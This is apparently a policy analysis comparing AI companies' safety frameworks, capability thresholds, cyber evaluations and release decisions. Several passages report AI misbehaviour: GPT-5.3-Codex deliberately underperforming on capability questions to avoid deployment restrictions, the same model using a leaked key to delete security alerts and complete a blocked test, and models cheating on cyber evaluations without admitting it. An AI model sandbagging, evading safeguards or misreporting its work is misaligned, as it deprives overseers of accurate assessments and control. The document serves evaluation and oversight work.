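OpenAI also leaves the required action partly undefined. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain, and it describes its list of possible safeguards and tests as illustrative. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found version 2 better structured than its predecessor but objected that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is much lower, so a cyberattack causing 10 billion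 dollars of damage would be catastrophic under its law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

One duty in the High row can be read in two ways. OpenAI's list of required actions calls for misalignment safeguards before any large-scale internal deployment, but the neighbouring description of the risk refers to models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The broad reading requires the safeguards for every High cyber model, while the narrow reading requires them only for models with both abilities. Readers have already disagreed about this in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI accepts a demonstrated lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment, which narrows the practical difference between the readings. On the broad reading,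 OpenAI would still have to demonstrate this before using the model widely.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. A release against the group's advice would therefore follow the procedure, although it might still violate the requirement for adequate safeguards.

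That leaves the exceptions. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It has to meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

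This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The third condition offers little protection in the case that matters most, because if a rival publishes the weights of a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. Protection then depends mainly on the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The exception also covers only "the level of safeguards", so it is unclear whether it could lift the halt on developing a Critical model.

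Rivals' behaviour can also affect the decision through the Safety Advisory Group's assessment. When the group assesses any High or Critical model, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this step publicly, so the absence of an announcement under the exception does not show that marginal risk played no part in the decision.

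### Promises that depend on other developers

Google DeepMind links its framework to what other companies do in more general terms. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company says in version 3.0 that the framework will lead to effective risk mitigation for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is a claim about how well the measures will work. Unlike OpenAI's exception, it sets no conditions for weakening them, and it does not release Google from any duty. But the company could cite it if it later wanted to revise its promises.

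Anthropic has gone further and rebuilt its policy around the problem. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version had already committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate mitigations in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

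Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

The two columns of Anthropic's table show part of the gap between its goals for the industry and its own pledges, though for some dangers they nearly match. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry standard for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. The columns differ more for models that could replace a leading specialist in creating new ones. The industry standard for those models would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels that the research institute RAND defines for protecting model weights.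 Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

A pledge to delay survives in an appendix, for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". These are models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research appears to be doubling the rate of AI progress. In version 3.4 the commitment depends on the competition:

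- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match their level of risk reduction and delay as long as necessary to do so.
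- **A competitor is close and has not shown that it is careful.** Anthropic makes no commitment to delay. It writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

In the terms of the laboratory games, Anthropic promises to cooperate only if everyone else does, so a single careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release it from the promise.

Anthropic also has rules for using marginal risk to justify a decision. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to similar risks from competitors, it must publish a comparison with them and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy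 decide. These rules require more approval than OpenAI's exception, but they do not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rivals.

The fourth question also takes some care to answer for Anthropic, which publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each release. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis at that time. If it concludes that an internally deployed model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore be using a model before the public analysis appears.

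Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cyberattacks. In version 2.2, the company named them as a possible serious risk but left the threshold for later. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the matter. A model whose cyber abilities would oblige OpenAI to halt development would not trigger any cyber clause at Anthropic.

### The dispute over Anthropic's pause

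In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

The first was that Anthropic's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial that it supported were also unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action.

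Its second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal discussion of AI safety in the United States had made little progress.

Finally, Anthropic doubted it could meet the highest requirements alone. It gave the example of RAND's top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND describes as currently impossible to achieve. Anthropic considered defining its future safety levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

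These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic stopped relying on fixed thresholds, but they did not require it to give up the pause, because it had previously handled ambiguity by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as with Claude Opus 4. The difficulty of acting alone bears more directly on the pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the least protected companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the pledge because of a problem it expected, before the pledge had forced it to stop.

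In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He objected most to the lack of any barrier that a model must pass before deployment. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, he wrote, but also decides what counts as one. He also pointed out that if the industry-wide list describes what safety requires, a company doing less is by its own account doing too little.

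Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more, and that it revised the policy openly before reaching the levels in question. In version 3.1 it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Semafor reported that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Defenders also note that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might loosen its requirements if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

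The warning weakens the charge of bad faith, but it does not show that the old promise was always conditional. Anthropic itself says it made the earlier commitment "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Freedom to pause is also much less than a duty to pause, since any company has that freedom without a policy. It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise through a procedure it had reserved the right to use. That differs from releasing a model in violation of version 2.2, which this charge does not allege, but the practical loss may be much the same for anyone who had relied on the promise.

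### Recording a revision

The two gaps between a shared goal and a company's conduct add up:

goal − conduct = (goal − pledge) + (pledge − conduct)

For the Magdeburg groups with an uncertain threshold, the two gaps were 42 and 81 chips, a total of 123. Suppose the players could have cut their pledges, just before giving, to the 77 chips they actually gave. Everyone would have kept their word and the pledge-to-conduct gap would have been zero, but the goal-to-pledge gap would have grown to 123 and the group would have been just as unsafe.

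In its first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the interval to six months, so the same delay would no longer have been a breach. This change is a reason to check whether the goal-to-pledge gap also widened, but it does not prove that it did. That depends on whether safety needed quarterly tests, and Anthropic argued that the shorter interval produced rushed ones.

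The record should also include when a commitment changed. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for those protections. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revised version did not require protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant danger came mainly from jailbreaks. That may be right, and we can't infer a motive from the date alone. But a reader who compared the release only with the version in force that day would miss the recent change.

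Each decision therefore needs three comparisons. The version in force on the day shows whether the developer broke its promise. The version before it shows whether the decision complies only because of a revision. The Seoul commitments, which stay the same when a company edits its own policy, show how far the promise itself falls short of the shared goal. For Anthropic's pause, the entry might look like this:

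| | Record |
|---|---|
| Shared goal | Stop if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold |
| Earlier pledge (version 2.2) | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable |
| Later pledge (version 3.0 onwards) | Delay highly capable models in two competitive situations |
| Date and reasons | February 24, 2026; ambiguous tests, political climate, limits of acting alone |
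| Goal-to-pledge gap | Wider |
| Pledge-to-conduct gap | Narrower for any later decision that only the earlier pledge would have forbidden |

Suppose Anthropic trained a highly capable model, could not show that catastrophic risk was contained, and released it because a less careful rival was close behind. The release would have breached version 2.2, but it could comply with version 3.4 if the company published the required analysis and obtained the approvals. In that case, the record should list the shortfall in the goal-to-pledge column, with the date of the revision that moved it there.

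The same comparisons apply to OpenAI's rewrite, although OpenAI had anticipated in version 2 that it would revise the text at this point. If the new text specifies safeguards and security controls for Critical models, it meets the condition in the halt clause. If it raises the Critical trigger or removes the halt, it widens the goal-to-pledge gap. A new version could do both, so the record needs an entry for each clause and the date on which OpenAI resumed or continued work that the old clause would have stopped.

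## Working out whether a model reached the threshold

A clause such as OpenAI's rule for High cyber capability applies only once somebody decides that a model has that capability. No test measures this directly. A developer runs the model on tasks that resemble the danger, then has to decide whether the scores mean that the model meets the framework's description. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk management standards treat these as separate steps. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, while risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria the organisation set beforehand. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model reached the threshold.

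In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues try to let outsiders check the second step. They propose minimum thresholds shared by all companies and, for cyberattacks, a specific test and rule.

### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI's decision about its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a company can apply a threshold without concluding that the model has reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, sets out the reasoning. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. It then used one test for each:

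- **Finding advanced exploits.** The model attempts professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string.
- **Operating consistently.** The model looks for flaws in real web applications and exploits them, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw.
- **Automating a whole attack.** The model attacks simulated networks in 15 scenarios. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

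OpenAI regards strong results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. It therefore has grounds to conclude that a model is not High if it fails any of them, but a model that passes all three may still not be High.

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three evaluations, though it clearly improved on only one, the simulated networks, where it passed 12 scenarios, up from 8. It matched its predecessor on the professional challenges and scored 90 percent on the web applications, up from 87. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, and it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

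There was also evidence against High capability. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate set from the security company Irregular. OpenAI's own simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. These results were not enough to show that the model had reached High.

The rule for passing a scenario also makes success fairly easy. For a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

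1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can still pass the scenario more often than not. This makes sense for ruling out a danger, because the test should rarely miss a real ability. But a pass is weak evidence that the model can carry out attacks reliably.

Doubt leads to more protection if safeguards apply unless the developer can rule the capability out, but it leads to a release without them if the developer must first establish the capability. Anthropic took the first approach with Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex. An outsider should record such a model as "treated as High", since the company may reverse the classification if better tests emerge. Until then, the company has accepted the same duties as if the model had reached the level.

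Using a low score to rule out a capability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

### The simulated network attack

Anterola and colleagues base their cyber threshold on The Last Ones, a test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test as a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. According to the news site The Decoder, the model starts without login details and has to get through about 20 machines to reach a protected database.

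Anterola and colleagues measure how often a model completes all 32 steps. They list GPT-5.3-Codex at 0 of 10 attempts, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 6 of 10. Some of AISI's own figures differ from theirs.

| Model | Anterola and colleagues | AISI | 95% interval for AISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 at the full budget | 0–52% |
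| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | not used | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10, since replaced | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's first result, 2 of 10. Its later result, 3 of 10, comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which does not explain the change. The same post attributes Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 to a newer version of the model, which AISI received after its first tests. Anterola and colleagues use the 6 of 10 in their account of Anthropic's decision on April 7, 2026, and describe it only as the more recent evaluation. Mythos Preview's result from before that decision was 3 of 10. When each comparison uses results from the same AISI report, GPT-5.5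 trailed Mythos Preview 2 to 3 at first and 3 to 6 later.

The intervals show how little ten attempts reveal. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a given count. For 2 successes in 10, the ends of the interval are the values of p at which

- the probability of 2 or more successes is 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.03;
- the probability of 2 or fewer successes is 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.56.

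GPT-5.5's first result could therefore come from a model that completes the attack once in 40 attempts or from one that completes it more than half the time. Even the gap between 2 and 6 successes is weak evidence that the two models differ in capability. If they were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

A score of zero is also easy to overinterpret. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of models with no completions as below 5 percent, but 10 failures are too few to show that. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail 10 times in a row in 11 percent of cases, and 5 times in a row in 33 percent. The upper end of the interval would fall below 5 percent only after 72 failures in a row.

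The models differ more clearly in the average number of steps they completed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 11 of the 32, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed 22. On shorter expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview, succeeding 71.4 percent of the time compared with 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were probably about equal on short tasks, and Mythos Preview was perhaps ahead on long ones.

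The network in The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it meets OpenAI's definition of High. The simulated attack alone does not support this, because the definition's criterion for automating whole attacks refers to reasonably hardened targets. They also cite the model's autonomous discovery of a real flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which is relevant to the definition's alternative criterion of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Given this evidence, nobody could rule out that Mythos Preview reached High, and it plausibly did, though that is less certain.

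### How the token budget changes the result

Evaluators limit how many tokens, or small chunks of text, a model may process during an attempt. If the limit is low, the model may reach it before finishing the task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have given every model, including Mythos Preview, a score of zero.

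AISI ran GPT-5.3-Codex 10 times up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times up to 100 million. Only the five longer runs could have ended in a completed attack, so a score of 0 of 10 overstates the evidence that the model was incapable.

In earlier work with Irregular, which it published as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI found that the success rate on cyber tasks rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. It gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. On this rule the same model would score as follows:

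| Token budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 18% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |

If a framework set its threshold at 20 percent, the model would be below it when tested with 10 million tokens and above it when tested with 50 million.

An attacker could easily afford the larger budgets. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A developer that wants to rule out a capability should therefore test with at least as many tokens as a plausible attacker would buy. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and it found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones. A low limit therefore understates capability most for the newest models, which are the ones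 awaiting a release decision.

Anterola and colleagues would fix the budget at 100 million tokens and standardize the software through which the model acts. This makes results from different companies comparable but does not show the most a model can do.

### A trigger that a single success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a developer to apply stronger safeguards once the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the model's success rate on The Last Ones is above zero. The developer would register the number of attempts in advance. They use the interval so that the decision does not depend on "a single noisy draw".

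The rule does not achieve this. For one success in n attempts, the lower end of the interval is the value of p that solves

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This is above zero for any number of attempts. It is 0.25 percent with 10 attempts and 0.0025 percent with 1,000. A model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed, so one success rules out a rate of zero, and the trigger is equivalent to "at least one success".

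One argument for such a rule is that an attacker can try again after a failure, so even a rare success may be dangerous. Anterola and colleagues also prefer a yes-or-no line because a company could dispute any particular percentage. But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they do not specify. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of setting off the trigger in 10 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. A developer can reduce that chance by registering fewer attempts.

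The one success might also be false. AISI reported in a post that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI saw something similar when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex in a scenario about evading security software. The model set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario. Somebody therefore has to check how a model succeeded before the success can count.

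A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed a small percentage, such as 5 percent, which would take at least 3 successes in 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 would have missed the threshold on its first result and met it on its later one, so the outcome would still have depended on a single attempt. Running more attempts would help more than changing the cutoff. A model that succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts has the same 20 percent success rate as GPT-5.5's first result, but its interval is 10 to 34 percent instead of 3 to 56 percent.

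The proposed trigger would also have come later than OpenAI's own decision. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows that OpenAI treated the model as High in February 2026, although it never completed The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues say that OpenAI and AISI identified a meaningful threshold in April, when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview became the first models to complete The Last Ones. They also present OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which verifies users who want advanced cyber capabilities, as a response to GPT-5.5, but the February system card shows that OpenAI had already announced the programme with GPT-5.3-Codex.

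A common minimum can reasonably be less strict than one company's rule. But a company that followed only this minimum could have released GPT-5.3-Codex without additional safeguards, so the trigger needs to be paired with a duty to act when a developer cannot rule the capability out.

### From success rates to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much damage a model like Mythos Preview could do if anyone could use it. They adapt their formula for expected harm to count only the attacks that the model would add:

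Added harm = q × N × P × h

N is now the number of attempts per year without AI, and q is the proportion by which the model increases it. P and h, the probability of success and the harm per success, refer to the added attempts. They apply this to ten kinds of attack. Two of the largest work as follows:

- **Ransomware and similar attacks on large companies.** Criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, and the model adds 10 percent, or 5,000. If 60 percent succeed, which was Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones, and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion.
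- **Phishing for passwords.** Criminals make 80 million attempts a year, and the model adds 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year. To bring it below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to

1 / 67.9 ≈ 1.5 percent

of what it would be with public access. Exposure here means the harm that remains possible, not the share of people with access. Excluding 98.5 percent of users would not be enough if the most dangerous ones were among the rest.

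| How the developer releases the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues stress that these inputs are their own estimates. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion a year, an outside estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep added harm below $1 billion, exposure would have to stay below 7.4 percent at the low end of that interval and 0.7 percent at the high end. The reductions for filters and vetting are also guesses. To replace them, an auditor would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, jailbreaks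 work and criminals take over legitimate accounts.

The calculation leaves out the use of AI for defence, which makes the total too high. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from the low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The formula also counts only additional attacks and ignores existing criminals who become more successful, which makes the total too low. If the model raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts from 50 to 60 percent, that alone would add $20 billion. The figure for internal use covers insiders, break-ins and theft of the model, but not harm that the model might do by itself, so it is not evidence that internal deployment is safe.

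The $1 billion limit in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues use the legal limit only as a reference for scale, and a total above it in their calculation does not mean that a release would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

The total also depends little on the model's score on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Low-skill crimes such as phishing, email fraud and common malware account for $49.65 billion of the total, and those estimates do not use the score. With GPT-5.5's success rate of 20 percent, the total falls only to $55.9 billion. With a rate of zero, it is still $49.9 billion, and the developer would have to reduce exposure to 2 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

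By this estimate, public access to a model that never completes the attack would still exceed the limit by a factor of about fifty. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and say they base their trigger on the change from no completions to some, not on the dollar figures. Still, either developers should have restricted earlier models just as tightly, or the estimates for low-skill crime are much too high. Deciding between these would require better data on how criminals use the models.

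### Biological weapons and AI research

Anterola and colleagues found no test for biological weapons equivalent to The Last Ones, meaning one that covers the whole process, that several companies have validated and that current models have not already mastered. They describe the process as a chain of stages, including planning, obtaining materials, preparing the agent and releasing it. The overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage.

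Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.1 percent chance of getting through all the later stages, for an overall chance of 0.08 percent. A model that makes the planning perfect raises the overall chance only to 0.1 percent. High scores on knowledge tests are therefore not enough to establish whether a model reached the threshold. GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent on a virology test where experts score about 22 percent, but much of the difficulty of making a weapon is in the physical work and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues warn that better design tools and automated laboratories are already reducing that difficulty.

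Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole process, with trials that measure how much a model improves participants' written plans. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the cutoff of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so Opus 4.5's result is very weak evidence that the true effect is below 2.

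The wording of a threshold can make it hard to judge whether a model has reached it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provided significant help. It concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger the policy was meant to address. It said it would probably revise the wording, and it changed the threshold the following month. Anthropic may have been right about the danger, but it published the interpretation it applied to Opus 4.7 together with the result, so it is hard for an outsider to check the finding against a rule fixed in advance.

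For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the pace of progress. A company would cross their threshold if its models' scores on a combined capability index rose at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, which they calculate from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast.

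This is well below five, but Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling. Five times the normal pace for three months produces one extra year's worth of progress, as does twice the normal pace for a year. By this measure, the Claude models had gained (2.66 − 1) × 134/365 ≈ 0.6 of a year in under five months, more than half of what the threshold requires. Anthropic also requires it to be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the acceleration, which index scores alone cannot show.

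### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity, applied the corresponding safeguards and published its test results. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7. That model was at least comparable to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues present the contrast as evidence that a formal threshold affects how a company responds.

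On April 30, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was not. Axios described the plan for Mythos Preview as a head start for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic held back general release although its policy did not require it to, while OpenAI released a model of similar ability to the public under a policy that did set conditions.

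Using the inputs from Anterola and colleagues, the estimated added harm from GPT-5.5 is about $33 billion a year if its release counts as public access with safety filters. The estimate for Mythos Preview is $0.32 billion, about a hundred times less, if its release counts as access for vetted customers only. The companies' arrangements may not fit these categories, and the assumed reductions in harm are guesses, so the ratio is only an illustration. Still, the company without a threshold quite possibly made the safer release.

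Anthropic's pledge on cyberattacks fell short of the shared goal, but its conduct went beyond its pledge. However, Anthropic could lift such a restriction at any time without breaking or revising its policy. The head start it gave defenders also depended on other developers, and Axios reported that this was disappearing faster than expected now that GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable. By contrast, OpenAI's classification required OpenAI to have safeguards at the High standard in place before release, and outsiders can compare its conduct with that requirement.

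## Comparing release decisions with the promise

Once a reader knows what a developer promised and whether its model reached the threshold, it remains to compare both with what the developer did. The comparison can end in five ways:

- Kept: the model reached the threshold, or the developer could not rule that out, and the developer did what it had promised.
- Broken: the model reached the threshold and the developer did not do what it had promised.
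- Disputed: the model reached the threshold, but the developer and its critics disagree about whether the developer complied.
- Unclassified: the developer never stated publicly whether the model had reached the threshold.
- Held back for another reason: the developer delayed or withheld a model although no threshold required it to.

These labels apply to single clauses. One release can have two outcomes, because a developer may satisfy one clause and miss another.

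| Decision | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out its threshold for biological weapons | Kept |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Above xAI's limit for dishonesty | Broken, though xAI said the limit did not apply |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out High in cybersecurity | Disputed |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | Google pointed to its evaluation of an earlier model | Unclassified |
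| Unreleased OpenAI model, July 2026 | OpenAI did not answer when asked | Unclassified |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Kept by OpenAI's account; disputed under its second framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on honesty and staying within its instructions | Held back for another reason |

### Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a kept promise, since Anthropic had the stricter protections in place when it released the model. The threshold probably caused the extra protection. Newman and colleagues recount that Anthropic had decided the worrying behaviour it found did not amount to major new risks. A company without a written rule could have decided then that no extra protection was needed. The example is a little weaker because Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before the release.

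Google's preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two months before, fits none of the five outcomes because the model had passed only the early-warning level for cyberattacks, not the threshold. It had become notably better at the kind of help that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. The alert led Google to start putting a response plan in place, but Google still released the model, as its framework allowed. The alert also made later decisions easier to judge, because Google could hardly claim surprise if a successor reached the threshold.

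### A numerical limit at xAI

xAI came closest to an outright breach. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in August 2025 xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will state things it has elsewhere treated as false. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

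Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies, so this is an accuser's account. But in its reported defence, xAI does not dispute the score and instead claims an exemption that, by Gallagher's description, was not in its policy. xAI had published the policy only a week before and could have included one. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do.

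xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the limit, so she presumably means the share of lies. If the test had 1,000 questions, a score of 49 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 52 percent. A fixed number makes a large breach easy to see, but a model can also pass by a margin too small to mean much.

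### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The accusation concerned misalignment safeguards, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

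OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability is combined with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. Gallagher notes that OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The timing of the clarification counts against OpenAI. A company that finds its own rule ambiguous can fix the wording before it has to apply the rule to a model, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done so. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, denied that the rule was ambiguous, as did Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler.

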